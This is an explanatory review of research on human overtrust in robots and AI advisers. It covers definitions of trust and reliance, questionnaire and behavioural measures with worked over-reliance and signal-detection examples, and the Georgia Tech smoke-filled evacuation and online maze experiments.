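# Behavioural overtrust in robots and AI systems: what people say about trust and what they do when the machine errs

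## What trust, reliance and overtrust mean

Overtrust means trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants. Researchers first studied it in people who work with autopilots and factory automation, and now study it in people who follow guide robots or take advice from AI systems. They measure trust mainly by asking people how much they trust a system or by watching what people do when it offers guidance. The results often match, but when they don't, a questionnaire alone is a poor predictor of what people will do when the machine errs.

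Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, describe an online experiment of this kind. They paid participants about $2 to find their way out of a simulated maze, with a bonus of up to $1 for a fast exit, and before each of two rounds they offered a robot as a guide. Imagine a participant whose robot guides her badly through the first maze and costs her the bonus. In the survey afterwards she reports that she did not trust it. A few minutes later the offer of the robot comes up again, and she takes it. Wagner and colleagues had expected stated trust and use of the robot to fall together after poor guidance. Instead, people tended to report a loss of trust and to go on following the robot. Their comments contained a plain reason: those who no longer trusted it still thought it better than no guide at all. (The same group has also offered people a robot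 guide in a real building, with smoke and a fire alarm.)

It is tempting to call this woman inconsistent. Whether she is depends on what trust means.

### An attitude and an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some researchers had equated it with the resulting behaviour.

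Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a person might believe that a guide robot found the exit last time, expect it to help her now, intend to follow it, and then follow it. Trust is the attitude, in this case her expectation that the robot will help, while reliance is the behaviour of using a system, following its guidance or accepting its advice.

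Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine," reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the decision. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The woman in the maze is close to that case.

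A third concept, stated trust, is what a person reports about their trust in a questionnaire or an interview. It can differ from their actual trust because people can misjudge their own attitude or adjust their answer to please the person asking. Some researchers also use "demonstrated trust" to mean behaviour. The term is harmless unless someone infers the attitude from the behaviour alone, since a researcher who defines trust as following the robot cannot identify people who follow it without trusting it.

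### Why trust requires something to lose

Wagner and Arkin (2011) define trust as a belief held by one party, the trustor, that another party, the trustee, will act in a way that reduces the trustor's risk, where the trustor has put some outcome of their own at stake. Lee and See call trust an "attitude" rather than a "belief", but Wagner and Arkin consider the difference inconsequential. Their more useful contribution is a new test for whether a situation calls for trust at all.

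Their worked example is the trust fall, in which one person leans backwards for a partner to catch her. Leaning is worth 6 to her if her partner catches her and −6 if her partner steps aside. Staying upright is worth 0 whatever her partner does. The situation demands trust because she must act before she knows what her partner will do, her partner's choice affects her outcome only if she leans, and she prefers being caught to staying upright and staying upright to hitting the floor. She trusts her partner if she leans back because she thinks it likely enough that her partner will catch her.

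If there is a thick mattress behind someone doing a trust fall, she lands just as comfortably whether or not her partner catches her. An onlooker therefore can't tell from her leaning back what she thinks of him. Under Wagner's definition there is no trust in this case, because the partner has no risk to reduce.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, note that participants in trust experiments must believe they are at risk and value what they could lose. In their example, investing $10 is riskier for a destitute student than for someone wealthy. A participant who does not care about the stake may follow a robot that performs badly out of curiosity, which a researcher could mistake for trust.

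The trustor must also see an alternative. Wagner and colleagues warn that an observer may mistake a decision for a sign of trust when the person felt there was no other option, or when social pressure made refusal feel impossible. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists failure to notice that a manual option exists as one of three causes of poor decisions about automation. Wagner and Arkin call the extreme case, in which every available action leaves the trustor exposed to what the trustee does, "forced trust".

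Anyone in the maze could decline the robot and walk alone, so this was not a case of forced trust. But if a participant expected to do no better alone than behind a bad guide, refusing the robot was no better for her than following it and losing, and the ranking that the trust fall depends on no longer held. Her second choice is then weak evidence of trust, and it is consistent with her survey answer. Wagner and colleagues came to doubt whether a small bonus creates the kind of risk that their definition requires.

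### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Unlike the earlier terms, the remaining ones compare a person's trust or reliance with the system's actual performance. An invented example helps to distinguish them: a phone app that names mushrooms from photographs and gets eight in ten right.

*Overtrust* is more trust in a system than its reliability warrants. If an app makes about two mistakes in ten, a forager who expects it to be right every time overtrusts it. She can also overtrust it by underestimating the harm an error would do her. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the system's reliability. A well-calibrated forager expects about two mistakes in ten and checks her basket accordingly.

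Three further terms describe acts. *Over-reliance* is accepting a system's advice or guidance when it is wrong, as when the forager cooks a poisonous mushroom that the app labelled edible. *Under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right, as when she throws away a good chanterelle that the app named correctly. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as when she keeps the chanterelle and discards the poisonous mushroom, although the app called both edible.

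Overtrust and over-reliance can occur separately, just as trust and reliance can, so one bad decision does not establish that a person overtrusts a system. A forager with an accurate view of the app will still sometimes over-rely on it, because she cannot tell some of its mistakes from its correct answers. Another forager may trust the app far too much but never over-rely on it, if it happens to be right about everything she picks that season.

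Someone who accepts everything a highly accurate system suggests will do well, but Raees and Papangelis point out that this is compliance rather than appropriate reliance, which requires the person to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. That is a demanding standard, and people often lack the information to meet it. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experimental studies of appropriate reliance and found that researchers still divide the concept up in different ways. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues complain in *Overtrusting robots* that research on robots has no shared framework for overtrust.

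Lee and See also describe two finer aspects of calibration. *Resolution* is how closely changes in trust follow changes in capability. If the app improves from five correct identifications in ten to nine and the forager's trust barely moves, her resolution is poor. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The app may be excellent on chanterelles and very poor on small white mushrooms. A forager who trusts it "about eighty per cent" for every kind of mushroom is calibrated on average, but she is in danger whenever she finds a small white one because she trusts the app too much there.

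Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation *misuse*, and its neglect or underuse *disuse*. Lee and See give examples of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley write that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is when they set the alarm's threshold. They use a third term, *abuse*, for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who have to work with the automation. Misuse and disuse both describe behaviour, so a researcher can identify either from a log of button presses without knowing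 what the operator thought of the machine.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers in this field often discuss automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information. They also often discuss what looks like its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person.

The definitions rest on different comparisons, however. To detect automation bias, a researcher compares the machine's suggestion with other evidence the person has, such as a gauge or a patient's chart. To detect algorithm aversion, a researcher keeps the advice the same and changes its source from a human to a machine. One person can show both. Suppose the forager believes her neighbour, an experienced picker, when he tells her that a mushroom is safe, but would have refused to eat it if the app had told her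 the same thing. This is algorithm aversion. The next day, alone in the woods, she shows automation bias when she trusts the app's claim that a mushroom is edible, even though her printed field guide shows a poisonous species with the same ringed stem.

Asking whether people in general trust machines too much or too little makes little sense without specifying a comparison. If most respondents to a survey prefer a human adviser to a machine, that is no evidence that they will catch the machine's mistakes when no human adviser is present.

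### When words and acts part

Stated trust and reliance can each be classed as high or low, which gives four combinations. This division is crude, since both come in degrees, but it shows where the two differ.

| | High reliance | Low reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **High stated trust** | The person reports trust and follows the system. Words and acts agree. | The person reports trust but does not follow the system, perhaps for lack of time or because the praise was mere politeness. |
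| **Low stated trust** | The person reports distrust but follows the system, perhaps because it seems better than nothing. | The person reports distrust and goes without the system. Words and acts agree. |

None of these combinations is a mistake in itself. A person who says she trusts a robot and follows it into a dead end has over-relied, even though her words and actions agree. A person who distrusts a reliable system and ignores it is also consistent, but she under-relies. The woman in the maze, whose words and actions disagree, may have made the best choice open to her. An experiment that records stated trust and reliance, but not whether the advice was right, can show whether people's words and actions agree, but not whether their reliance fits the system's actual performance.

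The two mismatches between reported trust and reliance need different explanations. Robinette and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a robot without reporting trust may have another motive, such as the novelty of following a robot. When people report trust but do not rely on the robot, the researchers suspect social desirability bias, the habit of giving the answer that seems most acceptable. But such people can also be sincere, like Lee and See's operator, who trusts the automation but has no time to engage it.

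Reported trust can therefore be higher or lower than behaviour suggests. The size of the gap depends on the task, the stakes and the alternatives, so researchers have to measure it case by case rather than infer it from a definition. In the maze experiment, for example, Wagner and colleagues replaced the bonus for speed by telling participants that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. With this change, participants' reported trust closely matched whether they followed the robot again.

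## How trust is measured by questionnaire and by action

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a machine, or they can watch what people do with it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures in the literature. Just over half are questionnaires or ratings, and most of the rest record behaviour. A few use bodily signals such as heart rate and sweating, but the reviewers advise against using these as a main measure.

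A questionnaire comes closer to the attitude itself, while an act, as with the woman in the maze, can have causes other than trust.

### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the most popular published questionnaire, a checklist of twelve statements, in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system." The other seven are positive or neutral, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system." To get one trust score, the researcher reverses the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all twelve.

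The checklist became popular despite weaknesses in how it was first tested. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about robots, expert reviewers point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they got from one to the other. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that answers lean towards the positive end. Researchers also disagree about whether trust and distrust are two ends of one scale. If the two are scored as one scale, a driver who finds her car's autopilot very dependable but is also very wary of it will score near the middle, as will a driver who has no strong view.

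*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the checklist more thoroughly. In the first study, 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant that picks phone plans, which had performed either well or badly. Trust scores were higher for the systems that had performed well. The phone assistant, for example, averaged 5.03 when it had performed well and 3.38 when it had performed badly. The scores, the story and a few facts about the respondent together accounted for 73% to 88% of the variation in how willing people said they would be to use the system.

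But saying that one would follow an imaginary assistant is also a self-report. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared a different trust questionnaire with how often people followed an AI's advice, and found that the questionnaire accounted for 18% of the variation. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly, but a questionnaire may predict people's intentions much better than their actions.

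Jian and colleagues' checklist gives a single score, or at most separate scores for trust and distrust. Ullman and Malle's (2019) Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (*MDMT*) is a questionnaire that separates the reasons for trusting a robot. Its sixteen items are grouped under reliability (for example, "predictable"), capability ("skilled"), sincerity ("candid") and ethics ("has integrity"). The first two groups make up capacity trust, and the last two make up moral trust. Respondents can skip an item that doesn't fit the machine, as "candid" might not fit a parking sensor.

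Separating trust in a robot's honesty from trust in its ability is useful for a guide robot, since an evacuee may be sure that nobody built it to deceive her but doubt that it can find the way out. Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* reported evidence from a study of 798 people that the components of trust are distinguishable. However, the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists no validity test in the chapter that presents the measure's sixteen items.

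Most researchers use neither questionnaire. Kohn and colleagues found that they usually write their own questions, often just one, such as "How much do you trust this system?" A single rating takes seconds, so a researcher can repeat it dozens of times in a session. Some researchers ask participants only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. However, results are hard to compare when researchers write a different question for each study. As a compromise, McGrath and colleagues cut Jian's checklist to three items and found that the short form predicted intentions in much the same way as the full one.

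### What goes wrong when people rate their trust

A long questionnaire interrupts the task, so researchers tend to save it for the end, when people have to answer from memory. The timing can change their answers a good deal. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants give feedback to a simulated AI system whose accuracy stayed constant throughout each task. Participants who checked how well it found objects in photographs thought it became less accurate as the session went on, while those who checked how it sorted texts by topic thought it became more accurate.

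Wording matters even when there is only one question. Robinette and colleagues asked participants in their maze experiments if they had trusted the robot when deciding whether to follow it. In pilot studies, some people took "disagree" to mean that they actively distrusted the robot. The researchers therefore added a third answer, "Trust was not involved in my decision," for people who had not thought about trust at all.

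Participants may also want to please the researcher. Anyone who meets a robot in a university laboratory can guess that the researchers hope for a favourable opinion of it. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for hints in an experiment about how participants are expected to behave. These hints can affect what people do as well as what they say.

Even an honest participant may not know why she acted as she did. If she followed a robot mainly because that seemed to be the point of the exercise, she may later say she trusted it, because trust is a sensible reason to follow a guide. Robinette and colleagues' survey included the statement "My decision to use the robot shows that I trusted the robot," which practically gives participants this explanation.

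### Six ways to watch people rely on a machine

In the simplest behavioural design, researchers offer people guidance and record whether they follow it. In the maze experiments, the second choice is more informative because participants had by then seen how the robot performed. People may follow a robot because they trust it, because it is novel, because they have no better plan, or because they have not noticed that anything is wrong. In Robinette and colleagues' pilot studies, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall, and participants did not understand that it had failed.

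In other experiments, a robot or program makes a request and the researcher records whether the participant complies. An odd or risky request can show how far people will go when a machine asks. But compliance is hard to interpret. A participant may assume that no researcher would let her do real damage, in which case she is trusting the university rather than the robot. She may also comply out of politeness, or because refusing would hold up the session.

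To study how people use AI advice, researchers often use a *judge-advisor design*, in which a person answers a question, receives advice and may then change the answer. Recording both answers lets researchers see whether the advice changed the person's mind or confirmed it. A person who switches may trust the adviser, or may have been guessing and had no reason to prefer the first answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, warn that people may cling to an answer they have already committed to, and that working alone first may reduce over-reliance. Results from this design may therefore understate how much people rely on an AI that gives its answer straight away.

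When a machine runs by itself, as an autopilot or a self-parking car does, researchers can record whether and when the person takes over. Taking over suggests distrust, especially because operators dislike switching between automatic and manual control. But operators also compare the machine with themselves. A skilled driver may take over from a system she thinks is good because she thinks she is better, while a novice may let a system she distrusts keep driving. Busy people also tend to leave the automation running, whether or not they trust it.

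Researchers also infer trust from where people look. An eye tracker records how often and for how long a person checks the part of the screen or road that the machine is handling, and less checking usually indicates more trust. Researchers can also count how often people verify a machine's advice, sometimes imposing a penalty for each check, such as a 30-second delay. But people may look away only because another task needs their attention, and Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people with too little to do may check a machine just to keep busy.

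Finally, researchers can ask people to stake money. In the economic trust game, a participant receives a sum and decides how much to send to a partner, knowing that the amount sent may triple. Researchers who study automation usually run the game after the main task and take the amount sent as a sign of the trust that has built up. This amount is a finer measure than a yes-or-no choice. But a cautious person may send little to any partner, and someone who enjoys gambling may send a lot to a machine she does not trust.

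Each of these acts has causes other than trust, so Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with questionnaires. They also recommend recording workload and perceived risk, the two other causes they mention most often.

### Why the machine has to make mistakes

A researcher can detect over-reliance only when the machine errs. When the machine is right, someone who follows it blindly and someone who checks every step and then agrees will leave identical records.

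The error must also be one that a person could notice. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If all of an AI's errors are random and it is more accurate than the person, her best policy is to accept all of its advice, so accepting an error does not show overtrust. The robots in Robinette and colleagues' pilot studies were unsuitable for a similar reason. A participant who follows a robot without realising that it has failed has had no chance to reject it.

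Researchers must decide how often the machine should err. If errors are as rare as they are in a good product, each participant meets only a few, and the researchers learn little about any one person. If errors are common, participants may learn that the system is poor and stop using it. Schemmer and colleagues trained an AI that could tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 86% accuracy, but chose the sixteen test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it also meant that participants received advice no better than chance without being told so.

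Most such experiments need some deception. Participants who know that the robot will fail will watch for it, so researchers plan the failure in advance without telling them. They may control the robot remotely or present prepared answers as the AI's. Honeycutt and colleagues told some participants that the system was learning from their corrections, although it never changed. To test overtrust in danger, researchers have to make people believe that they are at risk while keeping them safe.

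In a debriefing after a study like this, the researcher should tell participants what was staged and why, and can offer to delete the data of anyone who objects. The researcher can also ask whether they saw through the staging, since following a robot through a fire that one knows to be fake takes very little trust. Their answers are self-reports too, and some people will claim they knew all along.

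### The same rating from two different users

Once a machine has made mistakes, a researcher can count how often people accepted them. Suppose users A and B each answer 100 two-option questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. A accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. B accepts 60 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones. Afterwards, both rate their trust in the AI at 5 out of 7.

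Four simple measures need only the final answers:

- Agreement rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers
- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice
- Accuracy = right final answers ÷ all answers

With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. A therefore gets 76 + 5 = 81 questions right, and B gets 60 + 17 = 77.

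| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | 5 out of 7 | 5 out of 7 |
| Agreement rate | 91% | 63% |
| Over-reliance rate | 75% | 15% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 25% |
| Final accuracy | 81% | 77% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| Bias (c) | −1.16 | 0.18 |

A accepts three in four of the AI's errors and B accepts about one in seven, a difference that their trust ratings don't show. A still finishes with the better score, because she gains 16 questions on B by accepting more right advice and loses 12 by accepting more wrong advice.

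The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells right advice from wrong from how readily she accepts advice of any kind. The theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less sound to her. Right advice seems sounder on average, but there is some overlap, and she accepts whatever passes her personal threshold. Call the share of right advice that she accepts H, and the share of wrong advice that she accepts F. Then

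d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. *Discrimination*, or d′, is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as she gets better at telling them apart. *Bias*, or c, is negative for someone who leans towards accepting and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting.

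For A, H is 0.95 and F is 0.75, so d′ is 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97. For B, H is 0.75 and F is 0.15, so d′ is 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.71. B judges the advice much better than A, but she is too strict for an AI that is right four times in five. With the same discrimination and the best threshold for this AI, she would get about 86 or 87 questions right. A is already within one question of the best score her discrimination allows.

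A's over-reliance is hardly a problem on a quiz. But B's approach is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a third times the harm of rejecting a right one, and in medicine or an evacuation it could easily do far more. B would also do better if the AI were right on fewer than 75 of the 100 questions and both users kept accepting right and wrong advice at their current rates.

Measuring a single user's trust has practical limits. B met only 20 errors and accepted 3, which is compatible with a long-run acceptance rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. If she had accepted none, z(F) would have no finite value, and the researcher would have to adjust the figures before calculating d′.

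An overall reliance score can improve even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no sign that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently. The researchers caution against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

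### What the first answer adds

The measures so far don't account for what a person thought before seeing the advice, which Schemmer and colleagues consider a serious weakness. Some of the 15 wrong answers that A accepted may have been her own answers anyway, in which case the AI did not mislead her.

Suppose that A first answers alone, and gets 60 of the 80 questions right on which the AI is right, and 12 of the 20 on which it is wrong. Three more measures become available:

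- Switch rate = answers changed to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from the advice
- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Assume that A never abandons an answer that the AI confirms. She then corrects 16 of the 20 mistakes she made on questions that the AI got right, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. On the questions that the AI got wrong, she had already made the same mistake 8 times. She switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 7 times and kept her right answer 5 times, so her relative self-reliance is 5 in 12, or 42%. Overall, she switched in 23 of the 32 cases where she and the AI disagreed, a switch rate of 72%.

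Schemmer and colleagues report two measures together, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

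When they tried the two measures on the hotel reviews, with 200 participants, they found a difference that the trust ratings did not show. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it. Average trust was almost the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. But people who saw only the verdict corrected 30% of their mistakes after right advice, compared with 39% for people who also saw the words. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was about 70% in both groups.

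Schemmer and colleagues also propose counting reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A meets this standard because her 81 beats both the AI's 80 and the 72 she scored by herself. B fails with 77, despite being the better judge of advice. The standard suits an employer who cares only about the total score, but it is a poor guide to whether someone would catch a dangerous error.

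For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a person guesses that a hall holds 200 people, gets an estimate of 300 from an AI and settles on 250, the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined if her first guess equals the advice. Like the agreement and switch rates, it shows how much the advice influenced her, but a researcher still has to check whether the advice was good.

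### What researchers count in practice

Raees and Papangelis reviewed research up to 2025 and kept the 22 studies, out of 729 search results, that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance by what people did. Sixteen of these reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance as such. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance, although Schemmer and colleagues had introduced both measures only in 2023. Eight studies reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates.

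Studies do not always calculate over-reliance in the same way, so anyone comparing their rates should first check what each one divided by. User A accepted 15 of the AI's 20 errors, an over-reliance rate of 75%. She had answered 12 of those 20 questions correctly before she saw the AI's wrong advice, and she gave up 7 of those correct answers, which gives a rate of 58%. Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by all initial disagreements with the AI, which gives 7 in 32, or 22%.

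Twenty of the 22 studies also collected self-reports, most often of people's confidence in their decisions. The review lists a measure of trust in only nine of them. It omits at least one, since Schemmer and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust. Even so, fewer than half of the 22 studies appear to have the data to compare what people said about trust with what they did.

Twenty studies asked participants for an initial answer before giving them advice, so most of this evidence comes from a procedure that may reduce over-reliance. Twenty also used crowd workers or other lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers seldom track how the same people's reliance changes over time.

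They also point out that nearly all of these measures assume a question with one right answer and advice that a person either accepts or rejects. But a chatbot's reply may contain nine sound sentences and one false one, and a user may keep six of them and rewrite the rest. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to calculate an over-reliance rate in such cases.

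## Following guide robots in staged and simulated emergencies

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide people through a real building, then filled the corridor with smoke a few minutes later. They report that all 26 people in the main study followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it perform badly. When members of the same team simulated emergencies on a computer screen, half or more of the participants abandoned a robot that had failed them. The researchers also asked people about trust in both settings, and the answers mostly agreed with what people did.

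### A robot in a smoky corridor

The participants, most of them college students, did not know that there would be an emergency. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), the researchers told them, as a cover story, that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a comprehension test. The researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room.

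*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Georgia Tech's own account of the experiment, describes a brightly coloured robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, steered by a hidden researcher. It led 13 of the 26 participants straight to the conference room, but with the other 13 it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. Each participant then sat behind a closed door with a survey about robots and a magazine article while the researchers pumped artificial smoke into the hallway until it set off the alarm.

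Participants who opened the door saw smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red lights and pointing with two white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had never used that exit, but they knew another way out because they had come in through a doorway with exit signs over it. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, although the researchers had expected people to abandon one that had led them badly.

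The figure of 26 out of 26 covers only people who came out of the room and made a choice. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that two more people never left the room and that the researchers excluded another two. The group was also small, so even if all 13 people who saw poor guidance followed the robot, the long-run rate for people like them could be as low as about 75%.

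A more serious difficulty is that following the robot may have been a good decision. The back exit was real, and the smoke was in the hallway people had entered through. Gizmodo (2016) points out that they might have assumed the robot was sending them away from a fire near the entrance. Every participant had a robot present when they encountered the smoke, so the experiment cannot show how many would have walked away from the smoke unprompted. The robot's clear mistakes came earlier, on the way to the conference room. The main study therefore shows that a recent failure did not stop people from following the robot, which is a weaker finding than that they accepted wrong guidance.

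### The robot that pointed to a dark room

The researchers ran three smaller conditions with 16 more people. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. All five people in this condition followed it when the alarm went off, according to Computerworld. In another, also with five people, the robot stayed still. In the third, it pointed six people towards a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway.

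Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). Subtracting the other groups' counts from these totals gives the count for the immobile robot.

| Condition | People | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
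| Good guidance beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor guidance beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot declared broken | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Immobile robot | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot pointing to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **All** | **42** | **37** | **2** | **3** |

The robot was plainly wrong during the emergency itself only in the dark-room condition. Of the six people in that condition, two squeezed past a couch and went into the room, two stood next to the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two turned round and left. Robinette, Li and colleagues stress that most of the six did not take the safe way out, but the two who waited did not obey the robot either. The rate of over-reliance is two in six or four in six, depending on whether those two are counted. With so few people, even the lower figure is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 4% to 78%.

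The dark room also produced the most resistance. The researchers wrote that the only way they found to persuade people not to follow the robot was to make it err during the emergency. An error people saw while deciding seems to have mattered more than one they remembered from a few minutes before, though the comparison is based on six people.

### What the participants said about the robot

In the questionnaires, participants reported trusting the robot they had followed. Wagner, one of the researchers, notes in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that participants "stated trust in the robot". Their answers were consistent with their actions, but the robot's record did not justify that trust.

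Participants filled in a survey about robots after the poor guidance and before the smoke, but neither Georgia Tech nor Wagner reports a trust rating from it. Such a rating would show whether people had lost trust and then regained it. The trust participants stated after the emergency may partly reflect having followed the robot and reached an exit.

All six people in the dark-room condition said later that they would not trust the robot again. Gizmodo mentions this as a point in their favour. But nobody offered them the robot again, so there is no behaviour to compare with what they said.

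According to Wagner's slides, few participants noticed the exit sign, because they were concentrating on the robot, so most did not knowingly reject the marked exit. Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, although they reported a noticeable change in how confused they felt. Some may therefore have felt that they risked little by following the robot. The researchers acknowledged this possibility. They also acknowledged that participants may have followed the robot out of politeness, because young students tend to be trusting, or because they believed they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

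### The maze with money and the maze with a deadline

In the maze experiments of Robinette and colleagues, what participants said about trust differed from what they did only in the version with a cash bonus. Participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, each met one of three robots. A good one reached the exit within 30 seconds, a slow one took 90 seconds, and a third drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. Participants then chose whether to use the robot again in a second maze, without knowing that it would behave the same way.

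The researchers recruited 106 people for the bonus version and 129 for the emergency version, in which participants had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". They kept recruiting until 30 people had followed each robot in the first maze, so the later figures describe 90 people in each version, 60 of whom had followed a bad robot.

| | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the robot when first offered it | 85% | 70% |
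| Used it again after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Used it again after poor guidance | 70% | 50% |
| Reported trust after good guidance | 80% | 90% |
| Reported trust after poor guidance | 40% | about 36% |
| Correlation between trust and use, second maze (phi) | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Phi is a correlation between two yes-or-no answers. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when everyone who reports trust uses the robot and everyone else refuses it. Poor guidance cut stated trust by 53% in both versions. In the bonus version, however, people who had followed a bad robot were only 13 percentage points less likely to use it again than people who had followed a good one. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). In the emergency version, the difference was 47 points.

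In the two rows on poor guidance, stated trust in the robot was nearly the same in both versions, so the emergency mainly made people more willing to act on a low opinion that the bonus players shared. Whether the robot drove to the wrong place or took too long made no significant difference in either version.

Robinette and colleagues attribute the change to risk, but the emergency scenario also differed in other ways. The robot had arms and a sign identifying it as an evacuation robot, the instructions described a building instead of a maze, and participants were asked to act as they would in a real emergency. The bonus players believed that they could lose real money, while the emergency players received $2 whether they "survived" or not. One emergency player wrote that it "felt like a challenge", and others compared it to going for a high score in a video game. They certainly cared about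 getting out, but they could have cared in the same way about winning a game.

The timing of the survey could also have widened the gap. Participants rated their trust for the second choice only after finishing the second maze, when a bad robot had already failed twice. Some who said they had not trusted the robot may have trusted it when they chose it.

### Checking the reasons for a mismatch

Robinette and colleagues offer two explanations for mismatches between reported trust and behaviour. People who use a robot without reporting trust in it may have other motives, and people who report trust but refuse to use the robot may be giving a socially desirable answer. Only the first explanation fits participants' written comments well.

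In the bonus version, 20 of the 60 people who had followed a bad robot used it again without saying that they trusted it. Twelve of them mentioned curiosity, and two thought the robot would still do better than they would alone. In the emergency version, only about ten of the 60 did the same, but eight mentioned curiosity, so some people were evidently still experimenting with the robot while they were being told on screen to escape.

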